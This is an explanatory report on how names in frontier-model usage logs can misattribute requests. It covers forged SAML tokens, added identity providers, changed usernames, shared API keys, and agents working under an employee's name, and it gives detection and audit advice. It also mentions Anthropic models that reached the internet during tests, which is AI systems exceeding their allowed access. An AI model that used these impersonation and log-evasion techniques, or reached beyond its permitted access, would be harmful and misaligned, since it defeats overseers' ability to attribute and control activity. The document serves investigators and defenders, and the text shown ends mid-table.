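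Some applications let users sign in or reset a forgotten password with a link or code sent by email. Someone who controls a program that can read Alice's email could use such a message to sign in to the application as her. The application would record a normal sign-in by Alice, and only Google's logs would contain evidence of the program. A gateway that accepts only single sign-on avoids this problem unless the identity provider itself sends recovery messages to that mailbox.

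An investigator who suspects this should look for a sign-in message that arrived shortly before the disputed requests, then check what opened it. Google added Gmail events to the Reports API in August 2025. Google's *Schema for Gmail logs in BigQuery* includes the type of client that performed an action and a separate field for a human delegate, such as an assistant who manages an executive's inbox. The logs can therefore record the name of a person who uses Gmail's mailbox-sharing feature, but at most the name of an application when a program uses domain-wide delegation.

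### Application permissions in Microsoft's systems

Microsoft's products meet the same need with application permissions. After an administrator consents, a backup program can read every mailbox or file in the organisation without a user present. But the program calls Microsoft's services as itself, with a token that identifies the application and contains no user, and Entra ID lists its sign-ins separately from those of people. If the program reads Alice's file, the record should show that the program opened it, whereas Google's Drive log lists Alice as the actor and puts the program in other fields.

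Like Port's, this design is safer for attribution, because the main field names the party that acted. Microsoft's customers can still struggle to find the person behind the program, because anyone with the application's secret can use its permissions.

An application permission doesn't by itself put Alice's name on a model request, because the token has no user for the gateway to copy. The gateway can reject the request or log the application. Email is an exception because Microsoft offers a permission that lets a program send messages as any user. The recipient sees Alice as the sender, and only the logs show that an application sent the message.

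## Added identity providers and forged tokens

Bob can also leave Alice's account alone and change who may issue tokens, which username they contain, or who holds the key that signs them. Alice's password and security key keep working, and Bob's requests still appear in the usage log under her name. What an investigator can find afterwards depends largely on whether the company's identity provider was involved.

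### What an application checks

When the company first connects the model gateway to the identity provider, an engineer stores the provider's name and public key in the gateway's settings. The public key can verify signatures made with the provider's secret signing key but can't create them. The gateway then checks each token's issuer against the stored name and its signature with the stored key, and none of its checks involves Alice.

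In *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, draft guidance from the American standards institute NIST, Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) explain that applications rely on such tokens "in place of direct authentication". They contrast this with systems in which the application checks each session with a central server. That approach is usually considered safer because the server can end a session at once, but it is less suited to large decentralised systems and API calls, and it rarely works between organisations. Signed tokens involve no "phoning home", so the gateway never checks with the identity provider that it issued the token.

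Many of the incidents below involve SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), a token format from 2005 that predates the JSON Web Token. Its tokens are called assertions, and the application checks their signature and issuer, as it does with a JSON Web Token.

One identity provider can also rely on another. Microsoft describes a common arrangement in which an application trusts Entra, and Entra trusts a federation server on the company's premises, which checks the user's credentials. An intruder who controls the federation server can compromise the whole chain, even if Entra's keys are safe. The gateway receives only the last token, which Entra signed correctly, so the usage log can't show which system first identified the user as Alice.

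There are four ways to put her name in a token without touching her account, and they leave progressively less evidence:

| What happens | Who can do it | What the company's identity provider records |
|---|---|---|
| A second identity provider vouches for existing users | A super-administrator, using a normal feature | The new trust and the sign-ins that come through it |
| The identity provider sends one application a different username | A super-administrator or an application administrator, using a normal feature | The change of username, and a sign-in under the person's own name |
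| Someone makes tokens outside the identity provider | Anyone with a copy of its signing key | No issuing event |
| Someone abuses the vendor's internal tokens | Anyone who finds a suitable flaw | Possibly nothing until they change something |

### A second identity provider

Suppose the company buys Northfield, a firm whose 300 employees already have accounts at another identity provider. A super-administrator can add a federation trust, which lets all 300 open the company's applications with their existing credentials. Okta calls this inbound federation. Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation*, published in September 2023 after attacks on its customers, says the feature can save months in a merger, acquisition or divestiture. Parent companies also use it to give every division the same applications while letting each division run its other systems.

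Okta lets only its two highest roles, Super Administrator and Org Administrator, add or change an identity provider, although a company can give the permission to a custom role.

Callers persuaded IT service desks at several American companies to reset all the second factors on highly privileged accounts. The intruders used captured super-administrator accounts to add an identity provider they controlled. They gave users in it the same usernames as real employees, and could then open the companies' applications as those employees.

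Matching people by username is an ordinary setting. A sample configuration in Okta's guide to signing certificates automatically links an incoming user to the existing account with the same username, and its empty account filter doesn't limit which accounts can be linked. An auditor should ask which accounts each trusted provider is allowed to sign users in to. Northfield's provider needs to sign in 300 people, not including Alice.

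If Bob adds a provider of his own, the logs might contain:

```
01:50   administrator log   bob created identity provider "northfield-2"
02:10   sign-in log         alice signed in through "northfield-2"
02:14   usage log           user=alice   internal model   40 requests
```

The 02:10 entry is hard to interpret without the one before it. It records that another provider vouched for Alice, but not how that provider checked her identity. Bob runs the provider, so it may have checked nothing. Any record of a check is in a log he also controls.

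Okta tells customers to watch for the event `system.idp.lifecycle.create`, which records a new identity provider, and `user.authentication.auth_via_IDP`, which records a sign-in through one. About a week after publishing this advice, it added a broader search for every event that begins with `system.idp.lifecycle`, which also finds changes to existing providers. This matters because Bob could alter a trust that the company set up legitimately.

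Okta recommends an alert on the sign-in event for companies that don't use inbound federation. At a company that does, ordinary sign-ins would trigger it constantly, so the company could instead look for people who sign in through a provider that doesn't serve them. For example, a sign-in by Alice through a Northfield provider should stand out if she has never worked at Northfield.

The 2023 intruders left other traces that Bob would not need to leave. They signed in through anonymising proxies, from devices the account owners had never used. They reset administrators' authenticators, gave other accounts more privileges, and sometimes removed second-factor requirements. Bob already has the privileges he needs, so the new trust may be the only suspicious entry in the administrator log.

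The name in the log entry for the new identity provider also needs checking. At the companies Okta described, the intruders used super-administrator accounts they had taken over, so the entry would have shown the name of the account's innocent owner.

### Federated domains in Entra

In September 2024, Microsoft reported that Storm-0501, a criminal group that extorts money from organisations, had made a similar change in Entra. After gaining a Global Administrator's access, the group added a "federated" internet domain, which means that another identity provider handles the domain's sign-ins. This let the group sign in as other users without their second factors, and Microsoft saw it enter Office 365 that way.

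The group could impersonate a user only if it knew or could set the user's ImmutableId, the property Entra uses to match an incoming sign-in to an account. Entra fills it in automatically for accounts that it synchronises with the company's own directory. It is empty by default for other accounts, but administrators can set it. If Alice's account exists only in Entra, an investigator should therefore check whether someone recently gave it an ImmutableId.

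In some cases, Storm-0501 kept its access without deploying ransomware. A trust, like a grant of domain-wide delegation, can be much older than the activity in dispute. One trust also covers many people, whereas resets leave an entry for each account. If an investigator finds an unexplained trust while looking into Alice's case, every sign-in through it is in doubt.

Microsoft's 2025 report on the group describes an attack on a large enterprise with several subsidiaries. The group added its own Entra organisation to the victim's as a trusted domain, and could then sign in as an employee with all of that employee's Entra roles.

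The records didn't name the people responsible for two other actions in the case. The group captured a Global Administrator account that didn't belong to a person. It changed the account's password in the company's own directory, and the account that synchronises that directory with the cloud then changed the password in Entra. An investigator who looked only at Entra would have seen a routine program making the change. Later, the group sent its ransom demand over Microsoft Teams from a compromised user's account.

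Microsoft advises customers to look for two events, "Set domain authentication" and "Set federation settings on domain", and to confirm that someone meant to add the domain. An auditor should compare signing certificates as well as domain names, because an intruder can also add a certificate to a domain that the company already federates, which leaves the list of trusted domains unchanged.

Microsoft also recommends that Entra always check the second factor itself, even when another provider handles the rest of the sign-in. Bob would then need to get past Alice's second factor as well. He could reset it, or remove the requirement if his role allows, but either change should leave another entry in the administrator log.

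### A different username for one application

Bob can also sign in as himself and appear in a usage log as Alice if an administrator changes the username that the identity provider sends to the application. An identity provider can send different applications different usernames for the same person. Alice may be "alice" in most of them but "asmith" in an old finance program. In Okta's sample settings for an application, a template fills in each person's Okta login, but an administrator can replace it for a particular user. Companies need this when, for example, someone marries and changes their name. According to SecurityWeek's *Okta Impersonation Technique Could be Utilized by Attackers*, the administrator can then edit the username instead of deleting the old account, creating a new one and restoring access to every application.

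If Bob's username for the model gateway becomes "alice", the identity provider authenticates Bob but sends the gateway a correctly signed token that names Alice. The security company Permiso and the car auctioneer ACV Auctions reported this possibility in 2022. In SC Media's *Researchers discover way to impersonate Okta users in popular cloud environments*, Permiso's Ian Ahl gives the example of an attacker who logs on to Okta normally, then opens Amazon's cloud platform as another user, Sally.

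For Bob and the gateway, the logs might contain:

```
02:05   administrator log   bob changed bob's username for model-gateway to alice
02:10   sign-in log         bob signed in and opened model-gateway
02:14   usage log           user=alice   internal model   40 requests
```

An investigator who searches the sign-in log for "alice" will find no sign-in and may suspect a forged token. A search for everyone who opened the gateway shortly before 02:14 would find Bob. The device-bound key worked correctly, proving to the identity provider that Bob's device took part, but the usage log is still wrong because the token that reached the gateway named Alice.

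Permiso's *You down with IDP?* notes that the application's logs will attribute every action to the impersonated user. The impersonator passes their own second-factor check and normally isn't asked for the victim's.

The clearest evidence is an Okta event called `application.user_membership.change_username`, which records whose username changed, the application, the new username and who made the change. In Permiso's sample, the person who made the change is the impersonator, but an administrator can also change somebody else's username. If Bob changed Carol's username to Alice's, Carol would be the one signed in as Alice, and she might not know why she could see another person's work.

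The event lists a display name and an identifier for each person. In Permiso's sample, the impersonator's display name appears beside both usernames, and only the identifier, in the `alternateId` field, shows that one of them belongs to another user. A dashboard that shows only display names would make it look as though someone had edited their own details.

Most such edits may well be innocent. Permiso found both benign and hostile uses, and says companies set up some applications with different usernames on purpose. The sign of impersonation is a new username that already belongs to someone else in that application. A change from "alice.smith" to "alice.jones" after a wedding creates no confusion if no one in the application already had that username.

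Even that sign has exceptions. Ahl told SecurityWeek that some organisations use the technique to get around licence requirements, presumably by letting several people share one paid account. The usage log would then contain wrong names even though no intruder was involved. Attackers have used the technique to get into a chief executive's mailbox and to gain higher privileges in Amazon's cloud.

According to SecurityWeek, detection is simple in principle but beyond most organisations without help, because Okta's logs can contain tens of millions of sessions a day. This is a fair warning for a company that wants to catch every case as it happens. Investigating a single disputed entry is much easier, because it means searching for one type of event in one application. The search should cover past changes, because Bob can change his username back afterwards and the current settings will look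 normal. The investigator also needs to know which usernames the application had at the time.

More people can make this change than can add an identity provider. Okta's Application Administrator role allows it, as does a custom role that can edit users' application assignments. An auditor who asks only for super-administrators will miss some of the people who can put Alice's name in the usage log.

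An application that requires its own second factor is partly protected against this technique. Permiso found that GitHub runs its own check and can display a warning. A company could test its model gateway by giving a consenting employee another test user's username and seeing whether the gateway blocks the login or displays a warning.

Permiso reported its findings to Okta in July 2022, and Okta replied that this was expected behaviour. Okta later told SecurityWeek that the technique was "not a vulnerability" but a typical administrator function for troubleshooting other users' applications. That makes sense as a decision about what administrators should be able to do. But it also means an administrator can sign in as another user by changing a settings field, without the session record that some products with a "sign in as" button keep.

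Ahl explains that an administrator might impersonate another user to gain access they don't already have. Running Okta doesn't make someone an administrator of Gmail or of the company's cloud systems, so an Okta administrator who wants to read the chief executive's mail has to sign in as the chief executive. Similarly, Bob may not have permission to use an unreleased model, so signing in as Alice would give him access as well as hide his identity.

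### Tokens made with a stolen key

Someone with a copy of the signing key can forge tokens that name Alice as the user, without involving the identity provider. The security company CyberArk named this technique Golden SAML in 2017, after an older attack on Windows networks called the Golden Ticket.

If the gateway trusts the provider whose key the intruder has, the complete set of entries might be:

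```
02:14   usage log           user=alice   internal model   40 requests
```

Neither the administrator log nor the sign-in log has an entry for that night, because nobody changed a setting and the identity provider issued no token.

A forged token leaves more evidence when the stolen key belongs to a federation server lower in the chain. If the intruder presents the token to Entra, Entra treats it as a sign-in and issues its own token for the gateway. Entra's sign-in log should then show Alice, but the federation server has no record of issuing a token for her. An investigator who checks only Entra's log will think the record is complete.

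MITRE's *Forge Web Credentials* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, describes this gap, which investigators can look for by comparing the two systems' logs. MITRE lists other possible clues, such as a sign-in without a second factor, a token whose details don't match the user's profile, or a token used in distant places at the same time. An unusual token lifetime is another, since SAML tokens last an hour by default but a forger can choose any length.

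A careful forger can imitate Alice's usual details and keep the token's lifetime to an hour. Hiding the missing issuing event is harder, because the forger would have to add a false record to the identity provider's own log.

The best-known use of forged tokens was in the espionage campaign that investigators discovered in December 2020. It began with malicious code in Orion, a network-management product from SolarWinds. Galluzzo and Regenscheid say the intruders compromised administrator accounts with access to federation servers, obtained signing certificates and made "valid but forged assertions". They used the assertions to get past second-factor checks and collect valuable emails. MITRE attributes the forged tokens to APT29, a group that the American and British governments have linked to Russian intelligence.

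*Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020), an advisory from the US National Security Agency, describes intruders who stole keys that let them impersonate any user the single sign-on (SSO) system could authenticate. Other intruders had enough privileges to create their own keys, or "even their own fake SSO system", much as Storm-0501 later did. The agency stresses that these attacks do not show a flaw in the design of SAML or federation. The applications were working as intended when they accepted the forged tokens.

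Resetting Alice's password has no effect on a forged token, because the forger never signs in at the identity provider. Even if Alice also replaced her phone and security key, new log entries could still appear under her name. Microsoft advises resetting credentials as part of containing such an attack, which is sensible because the intruder may have taken passwords too. But only a new signing key stops the forgeries. MITRE recommends replacing the certificate on Microsoft's federation server twice in quick succession, because the old certificate may remain valid for a while after a single replacement.

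Forged tokens seem to be rare. Microsoft's incident responders counted 20 Golden SAML attacks on fewer than ten customers over two years, and its automated systems identified about 50 affected users a month worldwide. By comparison, Microsoft blocks more than 7,000 password attacks every second. The Golden SAML figures include only detected attacks, and these attacks are unusually hard to detect, so the true numbers are probably higher. Still, an investigator who finds no issuing event should first check whether the sign-in log is complete and whether anyone's username changed, because missing records are far more common than stolen signing keys.

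Anyone who can steal the key usually already has administrative control of the federation server. Microsoft says such an intruder can probably reach whatever they want by other means, but that forged tokens make detection much less likely. The main attraction of forging tokens may therefore be that someone else's name appears in the logs.

### Who can get at the key

Whether Bob can forge tokens depends mostly on where the signing key is. Three large cloud identity services keep the keys they generate away from their customers' administrators:

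| Service | Keys that the service generates | Keys from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Okta | It returns only the public part | A company can have its own authority certify the public part, while the secret part stays with Okta |
| Microsoft Entra ID | It gives customers no access to the secret part | Customers can upload a certificate together with its secret key |
| Auth0 | Administrators can't view or export the secret part | Some enterprise customers can upload their own key through an early-access feature |

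Okta's developer documentation shows that the service generates the key pair and returns a certificate signing request, which contains no secret. Microsoft says that it doesn't provide access to the private keys of certificates that Entra issues internally. Auth0's *Accessing a Tenant's Private Key* likewise says that administrators can't access the key. If a company uses only keys that its identity provider keeps private in this way, a super-administrator can still change trusts and usernames, but those changes go through the identity provider, which can record them.

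On access by vendors' own staff, Rogers (2020) wrote for Okta in *SAML Certificate Security* that encryption and special hardware ensure that "no system or employee has access to the private keying material". This can't be true of every system, since one of them has to sign the tokens. Rogers also writes that Okta monitors access to customers' keys and has measures to detect unauthorised access by an employee. The claim is best read as describing strict controls, which customers can't check for themselves.

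An uploaded key weakens the protection because it was created outside the service, and a copy may remain on a laptop or in an old email. Semperis (2024), an identity-security company, named the forging of tokens for applications connected to a cloud provider such as Entra "Silver SAML". Petri's *Silver SAML* recommends using only certificates that Entra generates, because nobody can export their keys. It adds that Global Administrators, Cloud Application Administrators and people with rights over an application can choose which key signs the application's tokens. Bob could therefore have a legitimate reason to install a key he has a copy of.

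People would often notice a switch to a new key. Okta warns that after such a change, users can't open the application until someone gives it the new certificate. If the gateway stores a single public key, Bob would need help from whoever runs the gateway, or everyone would be locked out. If the gateway fetches new keys automatically, he could make the switch without help and without locking anyone out, so the company should treat an unexplained change of signing certificate as seriously as a new federation trust.

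Companies that run their own federation server are more exposed. Unless they keep the secret key in dedicated hardware, it may be on one of their own machines, whose administrators may have no role in Entra or Okta. An administrator who obtained the key could put almost any employee's name in the usage log. The auditor should ask whether every provider in the chain runs in the cloud and, if one doesn't, who can administer its server.

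Microsoft advises customers to retire these servers, since a company without one has no such key to lose. Rogers also argues for moving identity systems to the cloud. Both companies sell the alternative they recommend, but the argument is sound where employees like Bob are the threat. Moving to the cloud shifts the risk to the vendor, where fewer of the company's own people can reach the key but one theft can affect many customers, as when the Storm-0558 intruders used a stolen Microsoft key.

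### The vendor's internal tokens

Cloud vendors also use tokens between their own services, and customers may not know these tokens exist. SecurityWeek's *All Microsoft Entra Tenants Were Exposed to Silent Compromise* describes a flaw, fixed by Microsoft in 2025, that let outsiders use internal "Actor tokens" to act as any user in another organisation's Entra system. Requests for the tokens left no log entries. Some changes made with the tokens did, and those entries showed a Microsoft service's display name beside the impersonated user's address.

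That mismatch is a useful clue but doesn't prove an attack, because some legitimate Microsoft operations also produce it, according to Elastic's detection rule *Entra ID Actor Token User Impersonation Abuse*. Reading data left no log entry, so customers had to rely on Microsoft to find out whether anyone had looked at their records. Microsoft and Dirk-jan Mollema, the researcher who found the flaw, both said they had seen no evidence that anyone had abused it.

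An employee who disputes a log entry could always suggest that an unknown flaw of this kind caused it, and the company could never completely rule that out. Unless the logs show a mismatch or the vendor has issued a warning, that suggestion deserves much less weight than a new federation trust or a changed username, which the company can look for in its own administrator log.

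## What logs of frontier-model use record about the person

In the examples so far, a usage log entry has contained little more than a time and a name. Real model services record more, and some of the extra fields can help an investigator when the name is wrong. But services differ a lot in what they record, and customers have to turn on many of the useful records themselves.

OpenAI and Anthropic each sell a chat product for organisations (ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise) and an API that lets customers' own programs call the models. Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure offer models as part of larger cloud platforms. A program often identifies itself to these services with an API key, a secret string that it sends with each request.

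| Service | Who the records identify | Network address | Device or session | Prompt text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | A user, by email and ID | At sign-in, but not for each message | Fingerprint of the connecting software at sign-in; conversation ID for messages | Yes |
| OpenAI API (audit log) | A user, or an API key belonging to a user or service account; administrative actions only | For people who are signed in | None listed | No |
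| Claude Enterprise | A user, by email and ID | Yes | Browser or program; device ID in one export, where available | Yes, by separate request |
| Claude API | An API key | Yes, but not for model calls | Program, but not for model calls | No |
| Amazon Bedrock | A user, or a role and session name | In one of two logs | Program, in the same log as the address | In the other log |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | A user or service account | In the audit log | None listed | In a separate log that names nobody |
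| Azure OpenAI | An Entra object ID, or nobody if the caller used a key | Yes, with the last part hidden | An ID for the request | Not by default |

OpenAI shows its documentation of ChatGPT Enterprise log fields only to signed-in customers, but Elastic publishes field lists and sample records for a connector that collects the same logs.

The chat products can identify users because they sign in. The two companies' APIs record much less about who called a model. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* explains that the audit log covers administrative events and is separate from the content of requests and responses. OpenAI's *Audit Logs* lists 59 types of event, such as creating a key or adding a user, and none is a call to a model. A separate setting controls how OpenAI logs data from API calls. The audit log records changes to that setting, so an investigator can see whether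 someone turned it off.

Anthropic's export service, the Compliance API, has a similar gap. For customers of the Claude API, it "does not log inference activities", meaning calls to the model, according to Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API*. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* describes a report that counts tokens (the units of text a model processes) by key, workspace and model, in intervals as short as a minute. If someone disputed the forty requests at 02:14, this report could show that a key was used in that minute, but not who used it or what they asked.

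On Amazon's and Google's platforms, an investigator may need to combine two logs. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes an invocation log that has the caller's identity and the full text, but no network address. CloudTrail, Amazon's general record of activity in a customer's cloud account, has the address. A sample entry in AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* contains the user's name, access key identifier, network address and calling program.

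According to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, the audit log for Gemini records the caller and the address but not the text of the exchange. The text is in a separate request-response log, which omits the caller and the address. Someone who finds a worrying prompt there must match it to the audit log by time and model. The request-response log also contains only a sample of requests, so the prompt may not be there at all.

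According to Journey of the Geek (2023), a practitioner's blog, Azure's log used to contain nothing that connected a request to a caller, but by January 2024 it included the caller's Entra object ID. The field can still be blank, as in a sample record in Elastic's *Azure OpenAI Integration*. Microsoft suggests that customers put their own gateway in front of the service to record each client's full address and Entra identity.

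An auditor should also check which records exist. Amazon's invocation log is off by default, and even when on, it misses calls through one of Bedrock's two endpoints. Google's data access logs are normally off too, according to Google's *Audit logging for Firebase AI Logic*. Anthropic's activity feed starts only when a customer enables it, and keeps entries for six years. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT Enterprise's compliance logs for only 30 days, so a company that wants them for longer must save its own copies.

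### Copied names and independent evidence

Most of the identity fields in the table come from the token. When Alice opens a chat product through single sign-on, the email address in its log is normally the one the identity provider sent. Azure's object ID is Entra's identifier for the account in the token. If an administrator has put Alice's name in the token, all these fields will identify Alice. An investigator who finds "alice" in the chat log, the cloud audit log and the monthly usage report may therefore have three copies of the same piece of evidence.

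For many callers, the name that Bedrock records consists of a role (a set of permissions that several people or programs can take on) and a session name. Bedrock only copies the session name, even though AWS says that Bedrock fills in every field automatically except a set of optional tags. With single sign-on, the session name usually comes from the identity provider's token, but a program that takes on a role can normally choose its own. A script could therefore call its session "alice" unless the company has a rule against it.

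AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution* (2026) announces support for tags on more kinds of call, so that customers can label each request with a team, project or environment. "Attribution" here means working out whose budget to charge. A gateway could usefully put an employee's name in a tag, but the caller supplies the tags, so the name would be only as reliable as the program that wrote it.

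The network address is better evidence because the service takes it from the connection. If Bob resets Alice's password and signs in as her from his home, the log contains his home address beside her email. The address helps much less if they work in the same office, where hundreds of people may share one public address. Azure replaces the last of the address's four numbers with asterisks, which leaves 256 possibilities. If employees reach the model through a company gateway, the outside service receives the gateway's address for everyone, and only the gateway can record the employees' own addresses.

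It can also be hard to connect an address to a particular message. In ChatGPT Enterprise, the entries might look like this:

```
Mon 09:05   sign-in log   alice   login success   203.0.113.8
Tue 02:10   sign-in log   alice   login success   192.0.2.34
Tue 02:14   message log   alice   desktop web     "Summarise the attached test results"
```

Alice signed in from home on Monday and stayed signed in. The second sign-in may be Bob's. The message record in Elastic's sample has a conversation ID but no address or sign-in session, so it doesn't show which sign-in the message came from. The time of the message makes Bob's sign-in more likely, but Alice may have been awake and sent it herself.

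The same sign-in log includes a fingerprint of the connecting software, computed from how it sets up an encrypted connection. The fingerprint distinguishes kinds of software better than individual machines, so two colleagues with identical company laptops will probably have identical fingerprints. Several services also log the user agent, a line of text in which a program identifies itself. A familiar user agent proves little because a program can send any text its author likes, though a strange one is still worth investigating.

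Claude Enterprise's audit export covers the past 180 days and includes a device ID, which Anthropic describes only as the ID that corresponds to the event, if available. An unfamiliar device ID under Alice's name would be a useful lead, but an ID that a program reports is weaker evidence than a device-bound key.

The prompt text is often the best clue to who was typing. Bob might paste in a file that only he had open, or return to a problem he had been working on that afternoon. But a prompt like "Summarise the attached test results" could come from anyone, and a careful impostor would ask about Alice's work. Reading the prompts also exposes whatever else Alice has discussed with the model, so a company should decide in advance who may read them and when.

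The text of a chat may be deleted before anyone reads it. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* warns that the feed doesn't record when a customer's retention policy deletes a chat, though it does record when an administrator changes the policy. If Alice's chats from the night in question are missing, the investigator should check whether somebody recently shortened the retention period. The feed also omits file names, and nobody can look up a name once the file is gone.

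The model services have their own identity settings, which an investigator could easily overlook. Claude Enterprise's audit export includes an event for activating a new single sign-on connection, and it distinguishes single sign-on logins from those through a Google account, an Apple account or an emailed link. OpenAI's API audit log records new identity providers for programs and the service accounts they map to. An administrator of the model service could change these settings without leaving an entry in the logs of the company's identity provider.

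### Keys that several people use

Even without impersonation, a logged name or identifier can be weak evidence of who used the model. The most common cause is probably a shared team API key. For example, one researcher creates a key for an experiment and puts it in a script, which the rest of the team copies. A year later, twelve people and several nightly jobs use the same key.

Services differ in what they log about a request made with an API key. Google Cloud logs every request made with a standard key under the one service account attached to that key. Requests made with Google's "express mode" keys produce no audit entries that the customer can see. Azure's OpenAI service records no identity for a request made with a key, according to Red Canary, a security company, which adds that keys are tempting because Azure generates them automatically.

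An API key that belongs to a person can make a log misleading. OpenAI's audit log can record that an action came from an API key and give the email address of the key's owner. If Alice made the key and a colleague uses it to change a setting, the entry identifies Alice. The log then has the wrong name, as it would if a hostile administrator had impersonated her, even though nobody touched her account or meant to deceive anyone.

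The key's identifier shows only that the caller had a copy of it, as with a service account's downloaded key. To find out who used it, the investigator needs the network address, the records of the machine that ran the script, or a gateway log. Google recommends that each user or program authenticate with its own credentials when a customer needs to know which one made a request. Giving each person a separate key would also help, as long as people don't share them.

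### Access to Mythos Preview through a contractor

The best-known case of unauthorised access to a frontier model may have relied on a borrowed credential. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview but decided not to release it generally because of its hacking ability. In April 2026, two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using the model since that day. The group met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to gather information about unreleased models.

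According to Bloomberg's account, as relayed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly guessed where the model was located, partly from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group reportedly entered with the contractor worker's credentials (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

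Bloomberg relied on a person familiar with the matter, but the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no evidence that the activity went beyond that environment. VKTR noted at the time that the company had not confirmed how the group got access or whether it had ended that access.

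If the reports are right, the group had working credentials from someone who held them legitimately, so it didn't need a super-administrator or a forged token. Requests from several people would probably have been logged under that person's name, or under an account for the whole contractor. The press accounts don't describe the log entries, so outsiders can't tell which of these was recorded, or whether an unusual address led to the group's detection.

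The case also shows that attribution can depend on other companies. About 40 organisations had official access to Mythos Preview, and David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people inside them probably had access too. Each organisation probably has its own identity provider and administrators. Unless Anthropic checks these users itself, a name in its log is only as reliable as the partner's sign-in system. A developer that shares an unreleased model should find out whether partners' employees have individual accounts and who keeps the sign-in records.

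### Agents that work under an employee's name

At six in the evening, Alice asks a coding agent to repair a set of failing tests and goes home. The agent works until three in the morning with her credentials. Every request is logged under her name, which is correct in one sense. But she set the goal and the agent chose the steps, so an entry at 02:14 may record something she neither asked for nor expected. With an ordinary script, she or a colleague would at least have written the steps beforehand.

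Some reports count an AI agent's work under the employee's name. A 2025 sample in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, lists one user's email address beside a day's activity of 15 sessions, eight sets of code changes and two requests to merge code. The field names show that Claude Code produced the changes and requests, but an export of only the email address and the totals would not show this. Distinguishing the agent's work from the user's matters more as agents account for a growing share of use.

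ChatGPT Enterprise's records for its workspace agents can include what started a run (a person's message, a schedule or an automatic signal from another program) and whether several people share the agent. If a schedule started the run, an investigator can look for the person who set the schedule. That person may have set it months earlier and forgotten about it.

In an individual dispute, the transcript is more useful than the count. Anthropic's *Compliance API* lets Claude Enterprise customers retrieve transcripts of Claude Code sessions, including sessions run on employees' own machines. The transcript should show what Alice asked for and what the agent then did. According to Anthropic, the activity feed also records when Claude Code's agent proxy, an intermediary program, exchanges an identity token for short-lived credentials. That record can help an investigator distinguish the agent's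 access from Alice's.

Background processes cause a smaller version of the same problem. Anthropic warns that an entry under a user "does not always mean the user took the action", because processes it runs on the user's behalf can be logged under the user's name. For example, moving someone's stored memories to a new system may produce such entries. Some of these have the address 0.0.0.0, but so do memory entries that people cause themselves. An entry for "viewing" a chat means only that an app loaded it, perhaps in the background, not that anyone read it.

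A log could avoid most of this confusion by naming both Alice and the agent, as delegation with a named actor allows. The investigator would then know which transcript to read, but would still have to determine who was responsible, since Alice may have given careless instructions or the agent may have ignored careful ones.

### What AI companies disclose about their own logs

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish much more about the logs they offer customers than about those they keep on their own staff. Staff may reach an unreleased model through an internal gateway that works quite differently from the products above. OpenAI described its research infrastructure and identity provider in 2024, but that description is too old to establish what its logs contain today. There appears to be no current public account of how any frontier developer attaches employees' names to requests for internal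 models.

Developers keep a great deal of internal text. After finding that some models had reached the internet during tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from its security team, evaluations, training and agents. The first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Such a scan doesn't require knowing who started each run, so the search is good evidence that Anthropic keeps transcripts, but not that it can link each one to a person.

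According to Anthropic's documentation, its customers' activity feed includes an event for an Anthropic employee accessing their data. The field for the employee's email address is always empty, so the customer learns only that someone at Anthropic accessed the data. Anthropic may well keep the employee's name in its own records, but the customer would have to ask for it.

Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, that "sophisticated insiders... remain out of scope for ASL-3", its security standard at the time. It explained that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet achieved. The statement concerns security in general, not names in logs, but a super-administrator with time to plan could plausibly count as a sophisticated insider. A board member therefore shouldn't assume that meeting the standard makes the logs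 reliable against such an administrator.

Who decides on access is just as unclear. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used developers' published safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports, along with regulations, to reconstruct how a typical frontier company controls its internal AI agents. They found fairly detailed public information about access controls and monitoring, but none about who is responsible for the access policy that those controls enforce. They stress that companies may have such people without disclosing it. The omission matters for attribution because whoever can change the policy can also change who can appear in the log.

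Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sort what a developer should report about insiders into means, motive and opportunity. Means covers how much an internal model would help someone do harm compared with public models, including whether it refuses dangerous requests from staff. For motive, they want a summary of background checks for high-risk jobs, any breaches of security rules, and the number of people the company has flagged as a concern.

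Opportunity is the part most closely related to the logs. The guide includes questions about the rules on who may use, fine-tune or copy each internal model, and about roughly how many employees and contractors have each kind of access. Other questions cover whether the company looks for unusual patterns in the logs, whether sensitive operations need more than one person's approval, and how the company handled past breaches. The guide also covers training against deception and coercion, and security tests in which an insider works with a foreign intelligence service. Keeping the answers confidential is sensible because a malicious employee could use the details, but it means the public can't judge them.

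Access counts could lead regulators to underestimate how many people can reach a model. Suppose a company reports that 40 employees may use a model without safety filters. If another 25 people on the help desk can reset those employees' passwords and second factors, up to 65 people can reach the model, but its usage log will contain only 40 names. A regulator who receives such a count should also ask how many people can change the credentials, usernames and trust relationships that control access.

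## Comparing logs to find a substituted name

The usage log looks the same however Bob gets Alice's name into it, but the other logs differ. Most methods leave his own name in at least one of those, and a company can find it by comparing the logs. The main exception is using a stolen signing key.

### Whose name appears in each log

The table below covers six ways Bob could send forty requests as Alice at 02:14. Two columns are for logs that the identity provider doesn't keep. A device log records activity on the company's laptops and phones, including who is logged in to each. A network log lists connections and the addresses they came from, which the company can often match to its own machines. The table assumes that Bob uses his company laptop on the company network, that every log is on, and that nobody has edited them.

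| Route | Administrator log | Sign-in log | Usage log | Device log | Network log | Attribution |
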